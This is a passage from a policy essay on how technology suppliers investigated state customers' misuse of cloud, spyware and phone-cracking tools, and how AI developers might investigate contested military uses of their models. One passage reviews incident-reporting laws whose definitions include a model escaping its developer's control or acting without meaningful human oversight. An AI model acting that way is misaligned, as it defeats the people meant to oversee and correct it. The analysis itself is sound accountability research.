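By their account, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily. The unit went from being able to keep the calls of tens of thousands of suspects to being able to keep those of millions of people. Sources described a goal of storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

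Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. One officer who had served in the West Bank described searching it for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. These accounts are anonymous, and no published document confirms them. The evidence that the archive existed is stronger, since it includes Microsoft's own papers.

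Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that the company had never known about the surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source found it hard to believe that managers at the Israeli subsidiary had not known, as they knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. The Israeli military's spokesperson said Microsoft had never worked with the military on storing or processing data, which does not fit with what Microsoft reported seven weeks later.

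### Microsoft's second review

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy. It said the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations" and promised to publish the factual findings. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some services for a unit of the defence ministry.

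In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that the investigators never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft doesn't read customers' content in this type of investigation. They used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

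The journalists calculated that 11,500 terabytes is about 200 million hours of audio. There are a little over five million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, so if every file were a phone call, the archive would hold nearly 40 hours for each of them. Recordings of suspects alone would not fill that much space. But a storage bill looks the same whether the files are phone calls, drone video or backups, and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

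Bills for transcription or translation would narrow down what the data could be, and an engineer's email might mention audio. Microsoft's records would not normally show whose voices were on the recordings, or what an officer did after listening to one. For that, Microsoft depended on people inside the unit who had talked to reporters. These sources explained what the data was, and the company's records could confirm its size, its location and the services the unit ran on it.

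This was enough because Microsoft was now asking a different question. In May, it had mainly asked whether its products had harmed people, which it could hardly answer from its records. In September, it asked whether a customer was conducting mass surveillance, which its terms forbid even if nobody can connect any call to a strike. Mass surveillance is large by definition, so it shows up in usage volumes.

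The change of question doesn't fully excuse the first review, which had also concluded that the ministry was keeping to the terms. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the Associated Press had already described the surveillance in February and linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. The Guardian added the archive's size, its location and the history of the deal. Microsoft could have looked up the size and location in May.

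### How much did Microsoft switch off?

Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft told the ministry that Unit 8200 had broken its terms, and that it withdrew some services from the Israeli military but left others in place. They wrote that this was the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began.

Microsoft said much less in public and did not name the unit. It refused to tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Hossam Nasr, an organiser with the employee group No Azure for Apartheid who lost his job at Microsoft after a protest, called the decision an unprecedented win but pointed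 out that most of the contract remained.

By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive out of the Netherlands, apparently within days of the August report. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this. According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), Israeli officials said the unit had expected to lose access and had backed up its data.

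The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about the move in December 2025. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes screenshots from whistleblowers that purport to show Microsoft helping with the transfer from 7 August, the day after publication, by raising the ministry's storage quotas. The quotas limit how much data a customer can move at once. The council argues that Microsoft began its review only after the data had left, and so hid evidence from European authorities.

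Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports Microsoft's reply that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice, and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last claim is plausible, because the investigators never meant to open the files and the bills were not moved. But the reply answers only part of the complaint, since a regulator or court could have demanded the recordings themselves, which were out of reach after the transfer. It also leaves out the quotas. The screenshots, as described, don't show whether an engineer approved the increase as a routine request or someone senior knew what it was for.

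### The final findings and what followed

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington finished its work after September and that its factual findings did not change. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft did not report the ministry's reply, and it did not restore the services.

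The company announced changes in five areas:

- stricter checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US;
- periodic reviews of its policies when circumstances change, and a fresh look at what should trigger extra checks;
- better guidance for staff on which uses it allows;
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns anonymously.

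The second item probably responds to something the investigators found in Israel. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported that the internal inquiry looked at whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military after 7 October, and that several people managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office.

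Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was stepping down, and praised the subsidiary's growth. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its conduct, according to The National (2026). If Globes is right, Microsoft's records and interviews were weakest where they mattered most, because the people who knew most about the customer had reasons not to tell headquarters. An AI developer with security-cleared engineers inside a military command could have the same problem.

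The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticised the summary for leaving out the departures, and noted that nobody had examined what the military stored. Microsoft had promised to publish the findings, but the summary describes them in a few sentences and gives no volumes or number of subscriptions. The only evidence it names is the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which Smith had already reported in September.

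At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, a shareholder proposal called for the company to assess how well its processes prevent customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights. The proposal had 58 co-filers and the support of the proxy adviser ISS, but another adviser, Glass Lewis, recommended voting against it, according to GeekWire. An investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League tied the proposal to the movement to boycott Israel. The board replied that the company already had a robust programme aligned with the United Nations Guiding Principles, The National (2025) reported. The proposal got 26.34 percent of the vote by Microsoft's official count, a respectable result for a measure that management opposed.

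The dispute continues. A new shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026), a social justice group in Seattle, extends the criticism to Palantir, which runs its software on Microsoft's cloud and supplies US immigration enforcement. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups rely on whistleblowers' technical logs, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its contracts probably contribute to violations of international law (Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026)).

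### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Microsoft also bid. The winners promised to build data centres in Israel, which keeps government data away from foreign regulators. Globes reports that people in the industry believe the terms make it hard for the companies to cancel.

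In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported, citing documents they had seen, that the terms also bar Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the Israeli government's access, even if the government breaks the companies' terms of service. An Israeli government lawyer had told reporters much the same in 2021, when they asked whether the companies could shut down services under boycott pressure. Israel had reason to want such a clause. A 2022 legal opinion from its justice ministry, which +972 Magazine obtained, warned that French and German supply-chain laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to the state.

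Nobody has published the full Nimbus contract. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Google and Amazon both denied the Guardian's suggestion that the contract helps them evade legal obligations. Neither is known to have reviewed what the Israeli military does with the service.

Google and Amazon run the computers and could presumably cut off an account in minutes, but if the reports are right, doing so would break the contract. A review under those terms could embarrass the companies without leaving them any action they were allowed to take. Anthropic had the opposite problem at the Pentagon, where its contract included limits but it couldn't see or switch off the model.

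### Paragon and Italy

Paragon is an Israeli company whose spyware, Graphite, lets a government read the messages on a target's phone. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp announced that someone had used Graphite against about 90 people, including journalists. The people it warned included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and two activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea.

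Within a week the Guardian reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Paragon had suspended Italy at once and ended its contract on 5 February. An Italian minister told parliament the following week that nobody had cancelled anything. In June, Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its contracts because the government and parliament had declined its offer of a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against the journalist.

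COPASIR, the Italian parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, published a different account that month. It found that the services had lawfully used Graphite against the two activists, but found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato. It described the end of the contracts as a joint decision made after the press coverage. Italy's intelligence department said it had refused Paragon's check because it would not let a foreign company into its records.

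Paragon and Italy agree that Paragon offered a check and Italy turned it down, but they disagree about who ended the contract and why. Paragon's explanation is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's dates, since Italy would have had to refuse the check within five days of WhatsApp's announcement. Perhaps the final break came later than the Guardian's source said.

Italy's refusal proves little about Cancellato, since few intelligence services would let a foreign supplier read a list of their targets. But according to COPASIR, Graphite does log each use on the customer's server, where Paragon can't read the log and the customer can't delete it. The committee could question the services in secret about their use of Graphite, which a supplier can't do. A week after the committee gave its answer, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that Graphite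 had infected the phone of another Fanpage journalist, but it did not establish which government was responsible.

### Cellebrite and Serbia

Police forces use Cellebrite's tools to unlock phones and copy what is on them. On 16 December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used the tools on the phones of journalists and activists and had then installed spyware. Amnesty's researchers had examined the phones and found traces of both the tools and the spyware.

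Cellebrite promised to investigate. On 25 February 2025, 71 days after the report, it announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It did not name them, describe its evidence or say what would let them return. Three days later, Amnesty reported that the authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone on 25 December, while the company was still investigating the earlier cases.

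### NSO Group

NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, the best-known phone spyware, says that its government customers run the system and that it can't see whom they target. But its contracts require customers to hand over their logs when NSO investigates a complaint. Anthropic had no similar arrangement with the Pentagon.

In 2021, NSO reported that it had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. It later reported suspending or terminating six more in 2022 and 2023, and for 2024 it reported three investigations that led it to cut off one customer. NSO gave no names, dates or findings with these figures, so outsiders can't check them, and it has an interest in looking strict while it tries to get off a US trade blacklist.

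An English court case revealed some details of one terminated contract. In August 2020 NSO's adviser Cherie Blair, a lawyer and the wife of the former prime minister, phoned Fiona Shackleton, a lawyer acting for Princess Haya in her custody dispute with the ruler of Dubai, to warn her that NSO suspected a customer was using Pegasus against her and the princess. The company later said it had ended that customer's contract, and the judge found that the ruler's agents had carried out the hacking. This is the only case here in which the supplier is known to have warned the people targeted.

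Critics doubt that NSO knows as little as it claims. In its lawsuit against NSO, WhatsApp used NSO employees' testimony to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024 a US judge found NSO liable for the hacking.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Records used | Who investigated | Time to a decision | Action | What the company published |
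|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first review | Press report, staff protests | Interviews and documents | Microsoft and an unnamed firm | About 3 months | None | Conclusions and blind spots |
| Microsoft, second review | The Guardian's report | Bills, internal documents, emails and messages | Covington & Burling, hired by Microsoft | 50 days | Some storage and AI services disabled for one unit | Message to staff; short summary in June 2026 |
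| Google and Amazon, Nimbus | Press reports, staff protests | None known | Nobody, as far as is known | No decision | None known | General statements |
| Paragon, Italy | WhatsApp's warnings | None; Italy refused a check | COPASIR, separately | 5 days, by the Guardian's source | Contract ended; Italy calls it a joint decision | Statement to a newspaper after 4 months |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | Amnesty's forensic report | Not public | Cellebrite | 71 days | Use stopped for unnamed customers | Short statement |
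| NSO, several customers | Complaints and press reports | Customers' logs, by NSO's account | NSO | Not public | At least 12 customers cut off or suspended since 2016, by its own count | Totals without names |

### What the cases that led to action have in common

In the Unit 8200, Italian and Serbian cases, somebody outside the company produced evidence about a specific customer and product. The Guardian had Microsoft's documents, WhatsApp had found the Italian attacks on its own network, and Amnesty had the phones from Serbia. Companies accused only in general terms of helping an army at war have issued statements but have not cut off the customer. Journalists could identify Azure because Microsoft's name was on the documents, and researchers could identify Graphite from traces on a phone. A language model leaves no such traces on the person harmed, so an AI developer may wait a long time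 for an accusation this specific.

The companies that acted also had a rule the customer could break and the freedom to stop serving that customer. Google and Amazon have terms of service, but reportedly lack that freedom. Under "any lawful use" terms, an AI developer might be free to stop serving the customer but would have no rule to cite.

The companies probably also found it easier to act because they had little revenue to lose. Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, and Serbia was a small market for Cellebrite. Paragon had just been bought by an American investment firm and wanted US government customers, who might be put off by a scandal over journalists. NSO's reported losses are the main evidence that a supplier will give up large contracts, and only NSO can confirm them.

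The public cases overrepresent companies that acted, because a company that looked into a complaint and did nothing has no reason to announce it. Microsoft's first review is public only because employees and reporters were pressing for an answer.

### Objections from both sides

Human rights groups welcomed Microsoft's decision but thought it far too narrow. Amnesty International (2025) wanted the company to investigate all its contracts with Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) described a letter in which the group and five partner organisations asked Microsoft to re-examine its contracts with every Israeli authority and end the relationship wherever its products were contributing to abuses. The six organisations argued that years of reporting should have prompted closer checks well before the Guardian's investigation. Microsoft responds that it carries out continuing due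 diligence everywhere and that the ministry is an ordinary commercial customer under ordinary terms.

The groups have a stronger argument than Microsoft on timing. In June 2026 Microsoft was still re-examining what should trigger extra checks, which suggests that the old triggers were inadequate. The groups' case on scope is weaker, because most of what Microsoft sells to the ministry is software such as Office. If a company had to rule out any contribution to abuse from a word processor, it could sell to almost no army.

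Critics also complain that these companies investigate themselves. Microsoft chose and paid Covington, and its lawyers directed the work, which usually makes the full report confidential under US law. Microsoft cites the firm's experience with independent investigations and its own customers' privacy. Privacy explains why nobody opened the recordings, but not why Microsoft won't publish its own storage figures, at least for an account it has already closed.

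Berger asks whether a private company should hold a "kill switch" over a state's intelligence work. He thinks technology companies can be a useful check on surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on security and intelligence agencies are poor judges of their own programmes. But he wants companies to be extremely careful before cutting off an agency that depends on them, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

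He also warns that agencies may stop relying on companies that might cut them off. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of the year. Both sides reportedly want to keep it, but on a smaller scale and mostly for simple applications such as desktop software.

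## What should a developer investigate, and whom should it tell?

When the Guardian accused Microsoft of storing intercepted phone calls, Microsoft could check its own billing records. An AI developer whose model runs on a classified network may have no useful billing records, and no law specifies when it should investigate a contested operation or what the investigation should cover. The developer can still learn something, and it can tell some people things it can't make public.

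### What should start an inquiry?

A developer could open an inquiry after any credible public report that links its model to a contested operation. It could instead wait for a red flag (a sign in its own dealings with the customer that something is wrong) or for evidence that the customer broke the usage policy. In the known cases, the choice of trigger would have made a large difference.

| Case | Credible public report | Red flag the developer could see | Evidence of a breach |
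|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and the Israeli military | February 2025 | None known; Microsoft had the usage figures | None public |
| Gemini and drone footage | February 2026 | July 2024, in a support request | Arguable, under the principles Google had then |
| Claude and the Maduro raid | February 2026 | None known | None known |
| Claude and the Minab strike | March 2026, for the Iran campaign as a whole | None known; Anthropic can't see the prompts | None, according to Amodei |

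Waiting for evidence of a breach is the worst way to decide when to investigate. A developer normally finds such evidence by investigating, so if it needs the evidence first, it will rarely begin. Under "any lawful use" terms, only an unlawful use can be a breach, and in a contested operation people are still arguing about what was lawful.

Red flags can give a developer early warning. Google's support staff had one about 18 months before the public heard anything. But a developer sees few red flags on an air-gapped network, because the customer decides what to report.

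Public reports don't depend on the developer's own records, so they can trigger an inquiry whichever network the model runs on. The main objection is that there would be too many reports to investigate. Maven supported almost every US strike in Iran, and a hostile government could plant stories to keep an American supplier busy. A developer can limit the number by acting only on reports that identify a particular operation, give evidence of serious harm or illegality, and offer some reason to think the unit involved had a product containing the model.

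Reporters also don't reach every war. Maven's part in the 2019 attack near Barisha took more than six years to become public. A developer should therefore treat a documented complaint from a human rights group, a victim's lawyer or one of its own employees the same way it treats a newspaper report.

A sensible rule would combine the first two triggers. After a credible report, the developer would spend a few days checking whether the unit had the model. If it did, or if the developer found a red flag in its own files, a full inquiry would follow. Evidence of a breach would matter later, when the developer decides what to do about the customer.

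### The steps of an adequate inquiry

1. **Preserve the records.** The developer stops deleting anything that could matter. If it hosts the model, that includes prompts and safety flags. Otherwise it means emails, invoices, support requests, delivery records and test results. It also keeps a working copy of the model version, because nobody can replay the inputs without one. On the same day it asks the cloud host and the integrator, in writing, to keep their logs.
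2. **Check whether the model was deployed there.** Contracts and delivery dates can show whether the unit could have used the model while staff were preparing the operation, which may have been weeks before it took place. If the unit couldn't have, the inquiry ends here.
3. **Question the integrator.** The questions should be narrow enough to answer without describing the operation. Did the unit have accounts on these dates? Which version was running? Do logs exist, and when will someone delete them? After what happened to Anthropic, the letter should also make clear that the developer is asking for information and not objecting.
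4. **Use cleared staff.** Employees with security clearances may be able to ask questions that others can't. They shouldn't go looking on their own initiative, because a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read a file that they don't need for their work.
5. **Appoint an outside reviewer.** A company that investigates its own model has an obvious interest in the result. The reviewer should be free to tell the public whether the developer's summary of the findings is fair.
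6. **State a finding and how sure the developer is of it.** The finding should deal separately with availability, use, influence and fault. US intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary for this, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. They keep that estimate apart from their confidence in the evidence behind it, and a developer could do the same.

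If the end user has opened its own investigation, the developer should speak to the investigators before it questions anyone who might be a witness.

### An invented case on an air-gapped network

Suppose a newspaper reports that an air strike on a grain market killed 31 people. Two unnamed officials tell the paper that the planners used a targeting product containing a developer's model. The model runs on an air-gapped network that the end user operates, and the developer has a contract only with the integrator.

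| Day | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops deleting its own records and saves every model version it has delivered | Works |
| 1 | Asks the integrator and the end user to keep their logs | The integrator agrees to keep its own; the end user doesn't reply |
| 4 | Checks deployment | Works: the integrator installed version 3 at that command five months before the strike |
| 7 | Sends the integrator five written questions | Fails: on day 20 the integrator replies that it can't discuss a customer's operations |
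| 21 | Has a cleared manager ask the end user for access to the logs | Fails: the end user decides that the manager has no need to know |
| 25 | Appoints a retired judge as outside reviewer | Partly fails: the end user won't grant the judge access, so the judge sees only unclassified records |
| 30–45 | Tests version 3 on a file about the market that it built from public sources | Works, within limits |
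| 60 | States a finding | |

The developer might be tempted to treat the refusals as a confession. Suppose the integrator has announced that planners use the language model on about 30 percent of targets, so the developer starts from 30 percent for the market. If the end user refuses 95 percent of such questions whatever the truth is, the refusal carries no information and the estimate stays at 30 percent. But the end user might be glad to deny a use that never happened. If it would refuse 95 percent of the time when planners had used the model and only 60 percent of the time when they hadn't, the estimate becomes

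(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

Militaries refuse to confirm or deny such things as a matter of routine, partly so that nobody can learn much from any one refusal.

The tests are more useful. Suppose version 3 calls the market a depot in 130 of 200 runs when the file includes an old record listing it as a military supply depot, but in only 6 of 200 without that record. The model evidently relies too heavily on an outdated record, a flaw the developer can fix and warn people about. The tests don't show that any planner gave the model this file or any other.

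An outside firm has already done something like this for Minab. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Vals, which evaluates AI models, had run Claude Opus 5.5 through simulated trials, and that the model marked the school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of them. Anthropic released that model after the strike, so the result can't show what an earlier Claude did in February, or whether anyone asked it. It does give Anthropic a weakness to investigate, which Vals found without any of the Pentagon's records.

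On day 60 the developer in the invented case can conclude the following:

- The unit almost certainly could have used the model.
- The chance that planners used it on the market is between 30 and 40 percent, and confidence in that estimate is low.
- Nobody outside the end user can tell whether the model's output changed the decision.
- The tests found a weakness in the model, but nothing connects it to this strike.

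The developer should also say whom it asked and who refused. It should not announce that it "found no evidence" of a contribution, because it was unable to look where the evidence would be.

The developer should also keep its finding open to revision. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) was still explaining the part played by the outdated record almost seven months after the strike. A developer that ended its investigation on day 60 might have missed that explanation.

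A developer also shouldn't use someone else's opinion to fill gaps in what it knows. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, when the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role unresolved. He may well be right, but his belief doesn't establish who approved the target.

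### What secrecy rules forbid

Information stays classified after a newspaper prints it. A cleared engineer who knows that planners used the model can't confirm it to a reporter, the families of the dead or an uncleared colleague, even after the story is published. Everyone who gets a clearance signs an agreement to this effect, and it still binds them after they leave the job.

The engineer can tell a cleared colleague only if the colleague needs the information for official work. A company with a facility clearance must have at least one senior manager who holds a personal clearance at the same level. In principle, the engineer could tell that manager, if the end user agreed that the manager needed the information.

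Uncleared staff have delivery dates, invoices and emails, which may be unclassified. But a standard clause in Pentagon contracts bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval, unless the information is already public. Integrators normally add their own confidentiality terms. Breaking these terms isn't a crime in itself, but the developer could lose the contract.

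The executive order that governs classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. An employee who thinks someone has done so can challenge the classification inside the government, but can't ignore it.

### Channels for cleared employees

Cleared employees can still report what they know to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose hotline accepts classified complaints over secure networks. Federal law also bars Pentagon contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against employees who report a contract-related violation of law to the inspector general, a member of Congress or GAO, among others. Employees must still share classified material only with people who have the right clearance.

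A 1998 law gives intelligence employees and contractors a separate route. They can take an "urgent concern" to their agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The law covers serious abuses and violations but excludes differences of opinion about policy, so it wouldn't help an engineer who only thinks a war is wrong.

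Pentagon policy on the law of war has long required contractor staff who accompany US forces to report suspected war crimes up the chain of command. This requirement could apply to the OpenAI engineers whose contract lets them work at combatant commands.

None of these channels leads back to the developer. An engineer could report a strike and an inspector general could investigate it, but the engineer's company might never learn the result.

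### Whom to tell, and what

The developer should tell the end user first, because the end user has the logs, secrecy rules don't stop a supplier from telling the military about the military's own operation, and a warning may prevent the next mistake. In the invented case, the developer should share its test results on day 45 rather than hold them for the final report. It should also warn the integrator, which can add a check to the product or change the instructions it gives the model.

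If the end user won't answer, or its answer conflicts with the evidence, the developer can go to an inspector general or a congressional committee. It may have no secrets to share, but it knows what the software records and where the logs are likely to be, so it can tell them what to ask for, including which version was running. The House Democrats who asked Hegseth about AI's role at Minab got no public answer. A demand for particular log entries would be harder to answer vaguely, and an official who received one would have trouble claiming later that they didn't know the logs mattered.

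A developer can usually tell the public about its own conduct, as far as its contracts allow, including when it opened the inquiry, whom it asked, whether they answered and what it concluded. Anthropic disclosed much less after the Maduro raid. Its spokesperson said the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation, "classified or otherwise", according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*.

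The words "or otherwise" go further than secrecy law requires, but there is a fair reason for a blanket refusal. If a company denied involvement whenever it could and stayed silent only when it couldn't, its silence would reveal its involvement.

The rest of the response is harder to defend. The spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance, and a source said the company was confident that the military had always complied with the usage policy. Anthropic could not read the prompts, so its confidence must have rested mostly on what other people told it, and a company should be careful about vouching for a use it can't comment on.

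The people harmed are the hardest to reach. NSO could warn Princess Haya because she already had a lawyer it could phone. After a strike, a developer would probably have to go through a lawyer, a monitoring group such as Airwars or a United Nations mission. It should first take advice about the families' safety, because a letter from an American AI company could endanger a family in a country at war with the United States. It can then tell them that it opened an inquiry, what it could and couldn't establish, and that it has kept its records in case a court asks for them.

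### Do the AI incident-reporting laws apply?

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares state laws from California, New York and Illinois. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's AI Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
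| In force | In stages | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reportable event | "Serious incident", including a death or a breach of fundamental rights | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | For high-risk systems, generally 15 days, or 10 after a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
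| Exclusion | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" | Same as California |

Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, writes that the EU AI Act excludes defence entirely. That is right for practical purposes, but the exclusion is worded for AI systems, and the Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A lawyer could argue that those duties still apply when a model is used in a weapon system. The Act treats many police uses of AI as high-risk, so a contested police operation in Europe could lead to a report once those rules apply.

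AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same way. One kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

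The Minab strike killed at least 157 people, well over the threshold. But even if someone proved that a language model had written a misleading summary of the site, summarising a file would not meet the other requirement. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without "meaningful human oversight" in a way that would be a crime such as murder if a person had done it.

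An AI agent that picked and struck its own targets could meet the last condition. A system whose human approvers don't really review its choices could perhaps meet it too. Stan reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, warned that faster targeting could reduce human decisions to a "rubber stamp". Neither state law specifies how much review counts as meaningful.

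Even then, the federal exclusion would apply if the strike was lawful, and someone would have to decide whether it was. A developer that filed a report would in effect be telling a state agency that the US government had broken the law, and few suppliers would do that within 72 hours.

The exclusion has gaps, however:

- It covers only the federal government. If a foreign army or a city police force used the model, the developer couldn't rely on it.
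- It belongs to the definition of catastrophic risk. "Loss of control" of a model that causes a death or injury is a separate kind of incident, with no minimum of 50 victims and no mention of the government. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows that the codified law keeps this structure and doesn't define "loss of control".

A developer could rarely use these gaps on a classified network. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and New York's from the day it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. A developer that can't see what its model does may never trigger either deadline. California's law also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer, but this exception wouldn't help a developer whose only contract is with an integrator.

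Members of the public can file reports too. A lawyer for victims could send one to California's Office of Emergency Services or to the new office in New York, which may review it but doesn't have to. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but victims can't sue under the RAISE Act. Developers' reports are exempt from both states' public records laws.

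California's law also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. It covers only employees whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. It wouldn't entitle anyone to give secret material to a state official.

Its rules on internal reporting would be worth copying for contested operations. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation, and brief its directors every quarter. A working channel like this at Google might have brought the drone footage request to senior managers before it reached a financial regulator.

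### Publishing totals instead of details

Technology companies already have a way to publish limited information about secret government demands. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, they wanted to show how often US agencies ordered them to hand over customers' data for national security reasons. In 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the numbers in ranges, and Congress put a version of this into law the following year.

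A company can choose among several formats. If it reports different kinds of order separately, the bands are wide, such as 0 to 999, but a single annual total for all orders can use bands as narrow as 0 to 99. When a service receives its first such order, the company may have to leave it out of its figures for 540 days, so that nobody can tell when the government began watching that service. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, and an appeals court in California ruled against it in 2023.

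A developer could publish similar totals for contested operations, but with bands this wide, a company that opened four inquiries in a year would report "0 to 99", the same as a company that opened none. Large platforms can use bands because the government's orders affect thousands of their accounts. Several developers could solve this problem by sending their figures to one body, which would publish a combined total a year later.

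Counting the questions a developer asks, instead of operations, might be better still. A statement such as "we asked about 11 operations in the past two years and received an answer about two" would show Congress that the present arrangement isn't working, without identifying any unit, place or date. No developer is known to publish such a figure for military use.

### The case for silence

Developers have serious reasons to keep quiet, the first of which is operational security. An enemy that learns which model the planners rely on can study its weaknesses and plant documents that exploit them. This is a good argument against publishing detailed test results or confirming what a model did, but it doesn't justify hiding that a developer opened an inquiry, which an enemy could guess from the newspapers.

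Unproven claims can also do harm. If a developer says there is a 30 to 40 percent chance that planners used its model, a headline will probably say that it admits a role in the strike. The end user might welcome this, since it shifts attention from the officers who approved the target to the software. A developer could reasonably wait for the official inquiry before publishing an estimate, but it should set a deadline. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab almost eight months after the strike. Meanwhile, the public had to rely mostly on anonymous officials, and a cautious statement from the developer would have been better than nothing.

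The fear of retaliation is the hardest to answer. A senior official told Axios that the Pentagon had to reevaluate its partnership with any company that would "jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters", and gave Anthropic's reported question about the Maduro raid as the example. Anthropic was later blacklisted, and the courts have split over whether that was lawful.

A single developer has no good protection against retaliation. It can reduce the risk by confidentially telling an inspector general or a committee before it says anything in public. It would also be safer if every developer followed the same procedure, or if a law required one, because an official would find it harder to treat a routine notice as a hostile act. Until then, a developer that publishes a finding risks losing contracts to competitors that stay silent.

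### What the United Nations Principles ask

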